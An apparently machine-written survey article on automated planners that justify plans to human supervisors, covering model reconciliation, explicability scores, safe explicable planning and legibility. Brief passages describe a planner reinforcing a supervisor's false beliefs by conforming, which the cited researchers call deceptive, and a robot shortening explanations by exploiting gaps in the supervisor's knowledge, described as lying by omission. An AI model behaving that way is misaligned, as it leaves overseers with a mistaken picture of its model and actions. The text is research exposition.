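# Automated planners that must justify their plans to a human supervisor

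## What does it mean for a planner to answer to a supervisor?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies planners, which are programs that work out a course of action before anyone carries it out. A planner starts with a description of the present situation, a list of possible actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads to the goal. Planners route trains, schedule switching on electricity networks and direct robots. In many of these jobs, a person called the supervisor reviews the plan and can question, change, approve or stop it.

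A supervisor rarely repeats the planner's search. Instead, they compare the plan with their own understanding of the task, which may be out of date or less detailed than the planner's model. They can therefore mistake a good plan for a bad one, or fail to see that a plan won't work. So the planner must find a plan that works and that also makes sense, perhaps with some explanation, to a person who judges it on different information.

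### Planning problems and plans

Most of the research uses a simple formalism called STRIPS. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) represents a planning model as a tuple M = ⟨F, A, I, G, C⟩. F is a set of facts, each either true or false, such as "the path from p1 to p8 is clear". A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment, and any fact not in the set counts as false. I is the starting state. G is the set of facts that must be true for the goal to be met, and all other facts may be true or false. A is the set of actions, and C gives each action a positive cost.

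An action *a* has preconditions, pre(*a*), which must hold before anyone can perform it. It also has add effects, the facts it makes true, and delete effects, the facts it makes false. The action is possible in a state *s* only if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and performing it gives the new state

*s*′ = (*s* \ dels(*a*)) ∪ adds(*a*).

For example, the action of moving a robot from point p1 to point p8 has the preconditions "robot at p1" and "path p1–p8 clear". The action deletes "robot at p1", adds "robot at p8", and leaves everything else unchanged.

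A plan is a sequence of actions π = ⟨*a*₁, …, *a*ₖ⟩. It is valid if every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the final state contains all the goal facts. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions, and an optimal plan is a valid plan with the lowest cost. These properties depend on the model. The same sequence can be valid in one model and fail at the second step in another, so Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, write the cost as C(π, M) and set it to infinity when π does not reach the goal in M.

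### Two maps of one building

The same paper gives the example that recurs throughout this literature. After a disaster, a human commander outside a building directs a robot inside it to take a picture at a certain spot. The commander's map predates the disaster, but rubble has since closed some passages and collapsed walls have opened others. The robot does not report every change it finds, because the commander is running the whole operation and has little attention to spare for updates. As a result, the commander's map and the robot's map increasingly differ.

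The commander expects the robot to take the path from p1 to p8, which is no longer passable. A second route runs through the corridor between p2 and p3, where the robot must first clear rubble, a costly action. The robot's optimal plan is a third route, from p6 to p7 and on to p5, through gaps where walls used to stand. The commander's map therefore has three errors that affect the task. It shows p1–p8 as clear, and it shows p6–p7 and p7–p5 as closed. Chakraborti and colleagues need to correct only p1–p8 to make the second route optimal on the commander's map, so the rubble between p2 and p3 is not a fourth error.

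Suppose each move costs 1, clearing the rubble costs 10, and the three routes take five, six and six moves.

| Route | Cost on the robot's map | Cost on the commander's map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected route, by p1–p8 | impossible (∞) | 5 |
| Rubble route, by p2–p3 | 16 | 16 |
| Fallen-wall route, by p6–p7–p5 | 6 | impossible (∞) |

The robot's best plan appears to the commander to go through two solid walls. The rubble route works on both maps, but to the commander it seems to waste 11 units. The commander would approve only the expected route without question, but the robot cannot complete it.

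The planner's model is its own description of the situation, the actions, their costs and the goal. The supervisor's model is what the supervisor believes the planner's model to be. The expected plan is the optimal plan in the supervisor's model. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) defines a plan as inexplicable when it costs more in the supervisor's model than the expected plan does, regardless of whether the plan is good.

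The planner has no direct access to what the supervisor believes, so it has to work from an estimate. In addition, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati note in *Human-Aware Planning Revisited* that a robot can only explain a plan from what it believes, which may be mistaken. A mismatch between the planner's model and the supervisor's therefore shows that at least one is wrong, but not which one. If a sensor has misread a shadow as a gap in the wall, the commander is right to object to the third route, and an explanation that persuaded the commander to accept it would do harm.

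The robot's and commander's models can differ in more than the map. The robot may have lost the use of an arm, or its goal may have changed since the commander last heard. A supervisor can also object to a plan when the two models agree completely. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) separates differences in the model from differences in the ability to draw conclusions from it. A commander with a perfect map of a large building may still overlook the shortest route. New facts would not help, but comparing that route with the one the commander had in mind might, and so might a simplified map.

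### What a supervisor can do, and when

A supervisor may have several different powers. The weakest is to watch the plan or the robot's movements and draw conclusions. A supervisor who can also question the plan may ask for the reasons behind it but cannot change it. One who can edit the plan may remove an action, require a waypoint or change the goal, and the planner must then find a new plan that fits the change. The powers to approve and to stop determine whether the plan runs at all. If the supervisor doesn't respond, a robot that needs approval stays where it is, while one that the supervisor can only stop keeps going.

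Much of the formal work covers only the weaker end of this range. Sreedharan and colleagues distinguish between people who debug a system, observe it or collaborate with it, then concentrate on the observer. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* likewise treats the human as "a passive consumer of the plan". This simplification keeps the mathematics manageable but leaves out what a supervisor does with a plan they dislike.

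Timing matters as much as the kind of power. Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, list six questions that a person may put to a planner. Four of them make sense before anything has happened:

- Why did you do that?
- Why didn't you do something else, which I would have done?
- Why is your proposal cheaper, safer or more efficient than mine?
- Why can't you do that?

The other two questions arise during execution, when events have departed from the plan or seem to have. The supervisor may ask why the planner needs to replan at this point, or why it doesn't need to. They may ask the latter because they noticed a harmless delay, or because the robot is following its plan but they expected it to do something else.

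Before execution, editing the plan takes some computing time and the supervisor's attention. Once the robot is moving, an edit has to start from its current position, with some of the budget already used. Stopping the robot also has consequences, because it may be left somewhere it was never meant to stay, such as halfway down an unstable corridor. After execution, the supervisor can only ask questions, and the answers can improve the next plan or the supervisor's map.

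### From expert systems to language-model agents

The demand that a program justify its advice is older than most of planning research. It arose in the 1970s around expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to specialist problems. One of these, MYCIN, was developed at Stanford to advise physicians on treating infections. Its developers recount in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* that the first explanation feature was a debugging command, RULE, that displayed the rule under consideration in the programming language LISP. They had the rules translated into English so that physicians could read them. Later they replaced RULE with WHY, which a user could repeat to trace the reasoning up towards the top goal, and added HOW, which traced it down the branches. When the group surveyed 200 physicians several years later, the physicians rated good explanation as the most important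 requirement for an acceptable consultation program.

*Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) described a gap in these explanations. Its example was a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. When asked about calcium, the program could report that it had set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 because the patient's level was above 10. It could not give the reason for the rule, which is that high calcium makes the heart more prone to dangerous rhythms under digitalis. The programmer had used that knowledge to write the code but had not included it, since the code could run without it. Swartout had a second program write the advisor from explicit medical facts and principles and record each step, which preserved the reasons.

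In the 1990s planning researchers turned from advice to collaboration. In mixed-initiative planning, a person and a program build a plan together, and either can take the lead. *TRAINS-95* (Ferguson, Allen and Miller, 1996) describes a system in which a manager arranged train routes by speech, typing and mouse. The program offered a solution as early as it could, and the manager then criticised, corrected or accepted it. The researchers deliberately limited the route planner to segments of fewer than four hops and had it pick paths at random, so that people would have to intervene. In one recorded session the manager accepts a five-hour delay at Toledo and then, a few turns later, reroutes a train to avoid a delay at Cincinnati, without giving a reason for either decision. Such preferences are hard to write into a model beforehand. Ferguson and colleagues also analysed an hour of people solving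 similar problems with each other, and found that suggesting actions made up only 23 per cent of the talk, slightly less than evaluating and comparing options. They concluded that the system would have needed its other parts even if the route planner had been perfect.

Operators of NASA's Mars rovers later used mixed-initiative tools, and ICAPS's *Workshop on Mixed-Initiative Planning and Scheduling* (2005) included papers on military planning and on an assistant for managing personal time. Explanation became a central topic again in 2017. The American defence research agency DARPA had launched a programme on explainable AI, aimed mostly at neural networks, and Fox and colleagues argued that planners were better suited to explanation because they work from an explicit model that a person can also read. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues objected in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*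 (2017) that most earlier explanations were a "soliloquy", based entirely on the planner's own model, and proposed correcting the supervisor's model instead.

The newest planners that answer to a supervisor are language-model agents, in which a large language model writes a plan and carries it out with software tools. Some carry out a plan only after a person has approved it. The plans are usually ordinary prose. Because such plans have no declared preconditions or costs, the definitions above fit them only loosely, and a supervisor can't formally test whether one is valid, let alone optimal.

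### What a plan does and why the planner chose it

Swartout's complaint about the digitalis program has a counterpart in planning. Suppose the commander asks why the robot on the fallen-wall route is going to p7. One answer is that p7 leads to p5. This explains what the step does in the plan, and planners have long kept the records needed to give this answer. Polyak and Tate (1998), in *Rationale in planning*, trace such records to the 1970s, when Tate's planner Nonlin noted which step needed each condition and which step supplied it. For example, step 4 might put up the scaffolding that must be in place at step 6. Later planners stored the same information as a causal link, a triple of the supplying step, the condition and the step that needs it.

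Such links can be useful in a long plan. Fox and colleagues describe a planner for an electricity network that reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon, with no visible benefit at the time. This was meant to keep the network within its thermal limits at the evening peak, when demand would have been too heavy to reconfigure it.

But the commander who asks about p7 probably wants to know why the robot is not using p1–p8. It is true that p7 leads to p5, but that does not answer the question. A log of the planner's search would not help either. It records how the program arrived at the plan, which is useful for debugging, but it usually shows that each step brought the robot closer to the goal, which would also be true of many plans the planner rejected. Explaining the choice requires comparing the plan with an alternative and showing that the alternative fails or is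 no better.

One procedure that Fox and colleagues propose is to run the plan up to the disputed point, insert the action the supervisor prefers, and let the planner continue from there. If the planner finds no way to reach the goal, that answers the objection. If it finds one, the supervisor can compare the new plan with the original. But this comparison can mislead. The planner may simply undo the inserted action and return to its original plan, which doesn't really test the supervisor's idea. The planner may also have minimised time while the supervisor cares about money, in which case the ranking depends on the measure.

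The procedure also needs the alternative as an input, and supervisors often leave it out. Fox and colleagues observe that "Why did you do A?" is often short for "I would have done B". Unless the supervisor names B, the planner has to infer it from its estimate of the supervisor's model.

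## How does the planner learn what its supervisor expects?

To work out which plan the supervisor expects, a planner first needs an estimate of the supervisor's model of the robot. The supervisor's past behaviour is a poor source for this because, as *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* points out, it shows how people see their own tasks, not what they believe about the robot. For example, a commander who always climbs over rubble may know that the robot can't. Researchers have tried several other sources, which differ mainly in how much someone has to know about the supervisor beforehand.

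### A model supplied in advance

Most of the theory assumes that someone gives the planner the supervisor's model, complete and written in the same terms as the planner's own. This is reasonable at the start of the mission in the rescue example, because the commander and the robot both begin with the building's blueprint. The robot can keep an unaltered copy and treat it as the commander's map, but the copy becomes unreliable once the commander hears about a collapse from someone other than the robot.

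Chakraborti and colleagues also assume that the supervisor is as good at reasoning as the planner. The planner can then find the plan the supervisor expects by solving the supervisor's model, and an optimal plan needs no explanation once that model agrees with the planner's own.

If nobody can supply a model of the supervisor's expectations, the designers can assume that it is a simpler version of the planner's own model. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* builds one by deleting a chosen set of facts from the starting state, the goal and every action. This only removes obstacles, so any plan that works in the full model also works in the simpler one. In the extreme case, it deletes every fact, and the supervisor is assumed to think that any plan would succeed. The planner then doesn't need to defend its own plan and only has to answer the alternatives that the supervisor proposes, by restoring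 the few facts that make them fail.

This works when the supervisor doesn't know some facts, but less well when the supervisor has false beliefs. A commander who believes a wall still stands between p6 and p7 will object to the robot's route. The planner can't foresee that objection from the simpler model and has to wait for the commander to question the step.

### Labels from people who watch the robot

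Another approach is to ask people how they interpret the robot's behaviour and learn from their answers, without writing down their beliefs. In *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015) assumed that people understand a plan by connecting each action with a task it seems to serve. They had people label each action in example plans with one or more tasks, or with none if they could see no purpose in it.

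They used the labelled plans to train a conditional random field, a statistical model that labels a whole sequence together. Each action's label depends on both the action and the neighbouring labels, so the same action can make sense in one plan but seem pointless in another. The trained model then labels plans that no person has seen. A plan's explicability score is the share of its actions that receive at least one label. Its predictability score reflects how well a person could anticipate the upcoming tasks from those already under way.

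*Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) describes a robot called Fetch that has to tuck in its arms and crouch before it can move, which looks unnecessary to people who don't know the machine. Suppose its plan is to pick up a block, tuck in its arms, crouch, drive and put the block down. If people label three of these actions "deliver the block" and leave the tucking and crouching blank, the plan's explicability score is 3/5, or 0.6.

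Zhang and colleagues tested the method in a simulated domain and with people who watched a physical robot. The robot's plans made more sense to people when it used the learned scores to choose them than when it considered cost alone.

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* extends the method to explanations. People receive various messages about the robot, such as "it must crouch before driving", and then label each step as either understandable or not. A model trained on these labels can estimate which messages would make every step understandable, and the planner picks the set that takes the least effort to communicate. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) introduced this approach for problems in which actions have uncertain outcomes.

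Labels have an advantage over a supplied model because they record people's confusion whatever its cause. A person may leave a step unlabelled because they lack a fact or because they failed to think the plan through. However, the labels come from people other than the eventual supervisor, so the method depends on the supervisor understanding the robot about as well as the labellers did. A model trained on newcomers' labels would have Fetch explain its crouch to an engineer who has already seen it many times.

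Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, propose a much simpler model that adapts to one person. For each action, the robot keeps a list of the actions that the user expects next. If its next action is not on the list, the robot explains the action and adds it to the list. In their survey, 33 people read about a kitchen robot that did something odd, such as opening the dishwasher before collecting the cups. Each additional point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3, which supports using surprise to decide when to explain. But the list doesn't account for circumstances. After one explanation, the robot treats opening the dishwasher at that point as expected, even on a day when the dishwasher is already full.

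### Belief spread over several models

A supervisor may be unsure which model describes the robot. *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) describes a supervisor who assigns probabilities to several models and updates them while watching the robot. One of these models, M₀, represents the possibility that none of the others is right. It gives every behaviour the same small probability, as if the robot acted at random, and the supervisor initially considers it less likely than the other models.

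For the other models, a common choice is to make cheaper behaviour more likely:

P(τ | M) ∝ e^(−βC(τ)),

where τ is the behaviour, C(τ) is its cost in model M, and β sets how strongly the supervisor expects the robot to keep costs down. When β is very large, the supervisor expects only optimal plans. When β is zero, every behaviour is equally likely, as in M₀. The explicability of a behaviour is the total belief that remains on models other than M₀ after the supervisor has seen it.

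In the rescue example, suppose the commander gives 75 per cent belief to the old map, 15 per cent to the robot's map (on which walls have fallen and p1–p8 is blocked), and 10 per cent to M₀. Let β be 0.2, and suppose that only the example's three routes are possible.

If the robot takes the rubble route, the old map gives that choice a probability of about 0.10, because the expected route would have been so much cheaper. The fallen-wall map gives it 0.12 and M₀ gives it 0.33. Multiplying each figure by the commander's initial belief yields 0.075, 0.018 and 0.033, and dividing by their sum gives the new beliefs. The same calculation for all three routes gives these percentages:

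| Route the commander sees | Belief in the old map | Belief in the fallen-wall map | Belief in M₀ | Explicability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected route, by p1–p8 | 95.3 | 0 | 4.7 | 95.3 |
| Rubble route, by p2–p3 | 59.4 | 14.2 | 26.4 | 73.6 |
| Fallen-wall route, by p6–p7–p5 | 0 | 79.9 | 20.1 | 79.9 |

Although the commander's main map rules out the robot's optimal route, that route is more explicable than the rubble route. The commander's modest suspicion that walls have fallen is enough to make it so, because the route fits that suspicion so well. Without the suspicion, all the commander's belief would move to M₀ and the route's explicability would be zero.

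M₀ also prevents a mistake in planners that try to reveal their goal through their movements. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues describe an office robot whose manager thinks it is delivering either coffee or mail. Without M₀, the calculation assumes that the manager never doubts both possibilities, so the robot could signal "coffee" by taking an absurd detour that is slightly less unlikely for coffee than for mail. A real manager would suspect a fault. Including M₀ accounts for that suspicion, which makes the detour a worse choice. The framework covers only single encounters, and its new predictions still need testing with people, according to the paper.

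### Explanations that hold for every candidate model

The planner may also be unsure which model the supervisor has, even if the supervisor is certain of it. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* represents this by marking parts of the supervisor's model as possible, each with a probability. A model with *k* uncertain parts represents 2^*k* candidate models. In one version of the rescue example, the robot is unsure whether the commander thinks that each of two paths is open, that the robot can use its hands, and that it needs them to clear rubble. These four uncertainties produce 16 candidates.

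The planner looks for one set of corrections, called a conformant explanation, that makes its plan optimal in all 16 candidate models, because explaining the plan separately for each could produce conflicting corrections. It only needs to check two extreme models. One makes the task as easy as possible, with every uncertain path open and no uncertain preconditions. The other makes it as hard as possible. A plan that works in the hardest model works in all of them, and if no other plan is better in the easiest model, none is better in the rest.

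Covering every possibility makes the explanation longer. In the example it has three parts, one of which is that the robot needs its hands to clear rubble, which the commander already knew. The planner could leave that part out and accept some risk. If it assigned an 80 per cent probability to the commander knowing the fact, and the plan made no sense without it, the shorter explanation would have a "robustness" of 0.8, meaning that it works in candidates with 80 per cent of the total probability.

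The planner can also ask its supervisor. In the book's example, the robot asks whether the commander knows that a certain path has collapsed. The commander says yes, which leaves only candidates in which the plan is already optimal, so the robot explains nothing further. The book notes that this could amount to lying by omission, because the robot uses gaps in the commander's knowledge to keep its explanation short.

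### Finding the mismatch in conversation

These methods need someone to list in advance what the supervisor might believe. A large language model might make that list unnecessary, because it can interpret an ordinary question and was trained on a lot of text about what people expect.

Verma and colleagues tested whether a language model could stand in for the supervisor by judging how a plan would look to a person. They gave 20 short situations to 100 people and to the versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 available in late 2023. GPT-4's answers closely matched the people's. The researchers then added that the observer could not see the robot, which made "can't say" the right answer, and GPT-4 failed in 19 of the 20 situations. When 20 other people watched a blurred video of one situation, 75 per cent chose "can't say". These results are too old to show how current models would do, but the method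 remains useful because a stand-in has to respond to what the supervisor can see, and ordinary test questions may not reveal whether it does.

More recent work uses language models to find the fact on which the person and the robot differ. Some of it also drops the assumption, made by the methods above, that the planner is right. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) makes that assumption, since it allows for uncertainty about the person's beliefs but treats the planner's own knowledge as the truth. Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, argue that in varied real settings neither side is likely to know everything relevant at the start. For example, the robot may know that the dishwasher is full, while only the person knows that a guest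 doesn't eat meat.

In one design, a conversation begins when the person interrupts, or when the person does something the robot did not predict and the robot asks why. A language model reads the reply and decides which of them lacks a fact, and what that fact is. If the robot lacks it, a second language model updates the robot's planning model, and the robot reports the change. If the person lacks it, the robot states the fact, and the person repeats it to confirm that they understood.

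The researchers proposed to test this with people and a robot preparing a dinner party, but they reported no results. They planned to measure how closely the two sides agreed and, separately, how accurate the person's beliefs were. Separate measures make sense because a conversation can also lead both sides to the same mistake. However, both sides would start with facts that were true but incomplete, so the experiment would not show what happens when one side is wrong and persuasive.

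*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system for a wheelchair with a robotic arm. The user might ask why the robot can't grasp the greenish cup. A language model picks out the action and the object and matches them to the robot's terms, such as "green_mug". The system then checks whether the robot's model includes this kind of object, whether the action is possible, whether the robot has located such an object nearby, and whether a precondition is missing. It explains the first mismatch it finds. The question shows what the user expected, so the robot doesn't need the user's whole model.

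The user can also correct the robot. If the robot reports that the microwave is closed and the user replies that it is open, the system changes the robot's record. If the user insists that a missing object is there, a model that interprets images looks for it and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view.

Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 prepared episodes, running each three times. It correctly explained every failure to locate an object and 78.8 per cent of the missing preconditions, and it gave the right advice for recovering a missing object 78.1 per cent of the time. The same language model did considerably worse without the robot's internal information. Many errors came from the names in the robot's database. For example, one cabinet was listed by its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the model sometimes mistook for an IKEA bag. Adding a dictionary of such terms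 raised the score for preconditions to 92.4 per cent.

These scores average the verdicts of one of the researchers and the language model that wrote the answers. No outside users took part, and the episodes concerned single actions rather than whole plans. Under the rule for corrections, the system accepts the user's word when the user contradicts the robot about the microwave, so a mistaken user can make a correct record wrong.

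### People do not compute optimal plans

Even a perfect model of the supervisor's beliefs may not be enough to predict which plan they have in mind, because people rarely calculate the optimal one. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* describes several shortcuts that researchers have proposed, such as dropping a line of thought as soon as it looks unpromising or looking only a few steps ahead. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* gives the example of a jet-lagged visitor with a map of the London Underground, who cannot compare every route.

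Suppose the commander and the robot have identical, accurate maps. The shortest route takes six moves but first leads away from the target. The commander looks only three moves ahead and expects an eight-move route that heads straight for the target. The planner calculates that the commander expects the six-move route, so it wrongly predicts that the commander won't object.

The probabilistic formula above reduces this error but doesn't remove it. With β at 0.2 and only these two routes to choose from, it gives the six-move route a 60 per cent probability and the eight-move route 40 per cent. A smaller β brings the figures closer together, but no positive value makes the longer route more likely than the shorter one. The formula treats people's departures from the best plan as random, whereas the commander's mistake follows a pattern.

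A better prediction would need a model of how people plan. In *Approximate planning in spatial search*, Kryven, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared several candidates in two maze experiments and noted that none is generally accepted for realistic tasks such as navigation. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) describes agents that plan a few steps, act, then plan again, and can err in their goals, plans or actions. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions whether explanations need optimal plans. In systems that combine separate actions with continuously changing quantities, such as a battery's charge, no algorithm can find the optimal plan in every case, so a supervisor could hardly expect it.

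In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) tried to model people's reasoning errors directly. In their study, people taught a program a rule for sorting cards by placing cards in two bins. Teachers tend to choose cards that illustrate the rule and neglect those that would rule out alternatives, so they may overestimate what the program has learned. The program compared each teacher's choices with several models of teachers with different degrees of these biases. When it detected a probable misunderstanding, it told the teacher which alternative rule it had not yet eliminated.

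Thirty people taught this program and two simpler versions. They chose more informative cards with the program that modelled their biases, and they rated its feedback as more useful (3.62, against 3.14 for each of the others). But they were no more confident that they understood what it knew, and the sessions were no shorter. Many said they could not tell the programs apart. The study covered only two biases in a simple game, and Callaghan and colleagues say the method must use less computation before it can handle more complex tasks.

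## What does it cost to produce the plan the supervisor expects?

A planner that has an estimate of the supervisor's model can use it to choose a plan that needs little or no explanation. This is called explicable planning. Chakraborti and colleagues set two conditions for an explicable plan π. It must reach the goal in the planner's own model, Mₚ, and its cost in the supervisor's model, Mₛ, must be close to the lowest possible cost there, C*(Mₛ):

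C(π, Mₚ) < ∞ and C(π, Mₛ) ≈ C*(Mₛ).

Neither condition requires the plan to have a low cost in the planner's model, so the explicable plan may cost more than the optimal one. The extra cost of conforming is the difference between the two plans' costs in that model. In the rescue example, the robot's best route costs 6 and the rubble route costs 16, so conforming adds 10.

The expected plan may also be impossible. In that example, the route by p1–p8 is blocked, and even the closest substitute, the rubble route, makes sense to the commander only after the robot explains the blockage. Conforming to the supervisor's expectations can therefore shorten the explanation, but it doesn't always remove the need for one.

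### Measuring the distance between plans

Cost is a crude measure of how strange a plan looks, because every plan that the supervisor believes impossible has the same infinite cost, however little it differs from the expected plan. In *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016) instead compared the contents of the plans, using three distances that each run from 0 (no difference) to 1 (nothing in common).

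The action distance compares the sets of actions in the two plans, A(π) and A(π′):

δ = 1 − |A(π) ∩ A(π′)| / |A(π) ∪ A(π′)|.

The causal-link distance applies the same formula to the plans' causal links, which record the conditions that one step supplies to another. The state-sequence distance applies it to the facts that are true after each step and averages the results. If one plan is longer, each of its extra steps counts as a difference of 1.

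Suppose a self-driving car changes lanes in three sideways moves and then switches on its indicator, but its passenger expects the indicator first. Both plans contain the same four actions, so the action distance is 0. If the passenger believes the first move requires the indicator to be on, the expected plan has three causal links and the car's plan has two of those three, so the causal-link distance is 1/3. If a state includes only the car's position and whether its indicator is on, the two plans differ completely after each of the first three steps and agree after the fourth, so the state-sequence distance is 3/4.

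To find out how much a person would mind the difference, Kulkarni and colleagues asked 20 licensed drivers to judge 40 simulated driving plans and mark each action as explicable or not. A plan's score was the share of its actions marked as explicable. The drivers also answered eight questions about how such a car should behave. All 20, for example, wanted it to signal before changing lanes. The researchers built the supervisor's model from the majority answers, leaving out two rules on which the drivers were divided.

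They then trained two models to predict the scores from the three distances. A linear model accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in the scores, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, accounted for 90 per cent. People's judgements were evidently not a simple weighted sum of the distances.

### Searching for an explicable plan

At each stage, the planner extends the unfinished plan with the highest predicted score and discards any extension that would exceed a fixed cost limit. When it finds a plan that reaches the goal, it records the plan and keeps searching for a better one.

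The planner can't stop at the first successful plan because a later step can raise or lower the score. Kulkarni and colleagues give the example of a car that turns left into a parking space, parks, and then switches on its left indicator. The first two actions make sense, so the score is 2/2 until the pointless signal lowers it to 2/3. Another plan might start badly and finish with a higher score.

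Ten people scored the explicable plans higher than the lowest-cost plans on all 13 new driving problems. In six of the problems, several plans tied for the lowest cost, so the planner could choose one that made sense at no extra cost. In the other seven, the explicable plan had a higher cost.

The researchers also tested a robot that delivered drinks and electronic devices. The robot carried both on one tray in the lowest-cost plans but made separate trips in the explicable plans, which always cost more. Nine people again gave the explicable plans higher scores, but they had good reason to prefer separate trips, since a drink could spill on the devices. That risk had a higher cost in the supervisor's model than in the robot's, so some of the extra cost went toward preventing a real accident that the robot's model had underrated.

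### Six actions for one photograph

In the rover example of Chakraborti and colleagues, the supervisor's expectations are out of date. A Mars rover has received an update that lets it carry all its rock and soil samples at once. A Martian who has been spying on it still believes that the rover must empty its store before taking another sample, and also believes that it must report soil and rock data from any spot before taking a picture there.

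When the rover is already in position, its optimal plan is a single action: take the picture. The Martian expects six:

1. Sample the soil.
2. Report the soil data.
3. Empty the store.
4. Sample the rock.
5. Report the rock data.
6. Take the picture.

If each action costs 1, the six-action plan the Martian expects costs the rover 5 more than its own optimal plan. The expected plan is perfectly explicable because it is optimal in the Martian's model and also works in the rover's. The rover could instead explain up to six differences between the models, but this may be impractical if it has little bandwidth.

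However, conforming leaves the Martian's false beliefs in place, so the rover has to take extra actions again at the next stop. Its store now holds a rock sample, and the Martian expects the rover to empty the store before sampling the soil, so the second picture takes seven actions. Pictures from ten places would take 69 actions instead of 10, not counting the driving.

Each repetition also strengthens the Martian's false beliefs, because the extra steps are expected under the old model but wasteful under the new one. The Martian would then be even more surprised on a day when the rover had only enough power to take the picture. Kulkarni and colleagues mention reinforcing a person's wrong expectations as an extreme use of these methods and call it deceptive.

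### Keeping the expected plan safe

Doing what the supervisor expects can also be dangerous. *Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2023) describes a robot that hands a box to a person. The person expects the robot to put the box down nearby, but there is a cup in the way. Knocking the cup over hardly matters if it is empty, but the spill could cause an electric shock if it is full, and the person may not be able to see which it is. Earlier planners used a weighted sum of cost and explicability, so a large enough gain in explicability could outweigh the danger.

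Hanni and colleagues replace the weighted sum with a limit. Their planner chooses a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every state. A policy's return is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards usually counting for less. If V(*s*) is a policy's return from state *s* in the planner's model, and V*(*s*) is the best possible return from that state, the policy must satisfy

V(*s*) ≥ δV*(*s*) for every state *s*,

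where the designer sets δ between 0 and 1. Among the policies that pass, the planner looks for those with the highest return in the supervisor's model. Because the limit applies in every state, it also holds at every step while the robot is acting.

The researchers tried this on a robot that brought a napkin to a dining table. The user expected it beside the plate, but a vase of water restricted the robot's arm. The robot's lowest-cost plan was to leave the napkin by the vase, away from the user. With δ at 0.85, the robot drove closer to the user and put the napkin beside the plate. With δ at 0.80, the robot could use a higher-cost plan, and it moved the vase out of the way first.

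The guarantee concerns average returns, so it makes a robot safe only if dangerous behaviour lowers the average below the limit. Suppose the best policy has a return of 100 and δ is 0.9. Another policy also has a return of 100, except for a 1 per cent chance of an accident that lowers it by 1,000. Its average return is 90, so it passes. The limit also works only when returns are positive. If the best policy from some state has a return of −10, a δ of 0.9 requires at least −9, which no policy can achieve. The limit offers no protection if the planner treats the cup as empty when it is not.

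Computing time is another obstacle. Finding every suitable policy took 164 minutes on a grid of only 20 squares, with δ at 0.85. A method that returned just one took less than a second.

Hanni, Montaño and Zhang (2025), in *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, developed a version for robots that learn by trial and error. It sets separate limits on unsafe behaviour and task performance, so a robot can't make up for being unsafe by doing the task well. In their tests, robots trained without a safety limit entered hazardous areas. But the safety limit applies to the average across runs, so it doesn't rule out an accident on a particular run.

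### Legible and predictable plans

An explicable plan matches what the supervisor expects, but it may not reveal what the robot will do next. Sreedharan and colleagues distinguish it from a legible plan, which reduces the supervisor's uncertainty about the robot's goal or model, and a predictable plan, which reduces the number of ways the robot could complete a task the supervisor already knows.

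Suppose a robot starts at the bottom left of a grid with three points on each side. It is going to the top right, but the supervisor thinks the bottom right and top left are also possible destinations. Six shortest routes lead to the top right, each with four moves. All six are equally explicable to a supervisor who expects the robot to go there, but they differ in what the supervisor can infer about the destination along the way.

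| First two moves | Shortest ways left to reach the top right | Goals that still fit the moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right, right | 1 | Top right, bottom right |
| Right, up | 2 | Top right |

Going right twice is more predictable for a supervisor who knows the goal, because only one shortest path to the goal then remains. Going right and then up is more legible for a supervisor who doesn't know the goal, because that route would be a detour to either of the other corners. A plan can also be predictable without being explicable. If a robot takes a strange detour that leaves it only one way to continue, the supervisor can foresee the rest without understanding why the robot took the detour.

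These differences matter most to a supervisor who watches the robot move. A supervisor who reviews the full plan beforehand can read the next step, and usually the goal, from it.

Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, produce legible plans without building a special planner. An existing program first generates up to 200 different plans for the robot's goal. The method translates each plan into the supervisor's model and estimates, after every step, how likely the supervisor would think each possible goal. It does this by calculating

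R is the cost of the best plan that reaches the goal, divided by the cost of the best plan that reaches the goal and includes the actions seen so far.

R is lower the more the observed actions look like a detour from a goal. The estimated probability of those actions given the goal is proportional to e^(R/τ), where a smaller τ makes the supervisor more sensitive to detours.

In the grid example, R for the top right, the true goal, is 1 after either pair of moves. After "right, up", R is 0.5 for each of the other two goals. If τ is 0.25 and all three goals are equally likely at the start, the supervisor would give the true goal a probability of 79 per cent. After "right, right", that probability would be only 48 per cent, because R for the bottom right is also 1.

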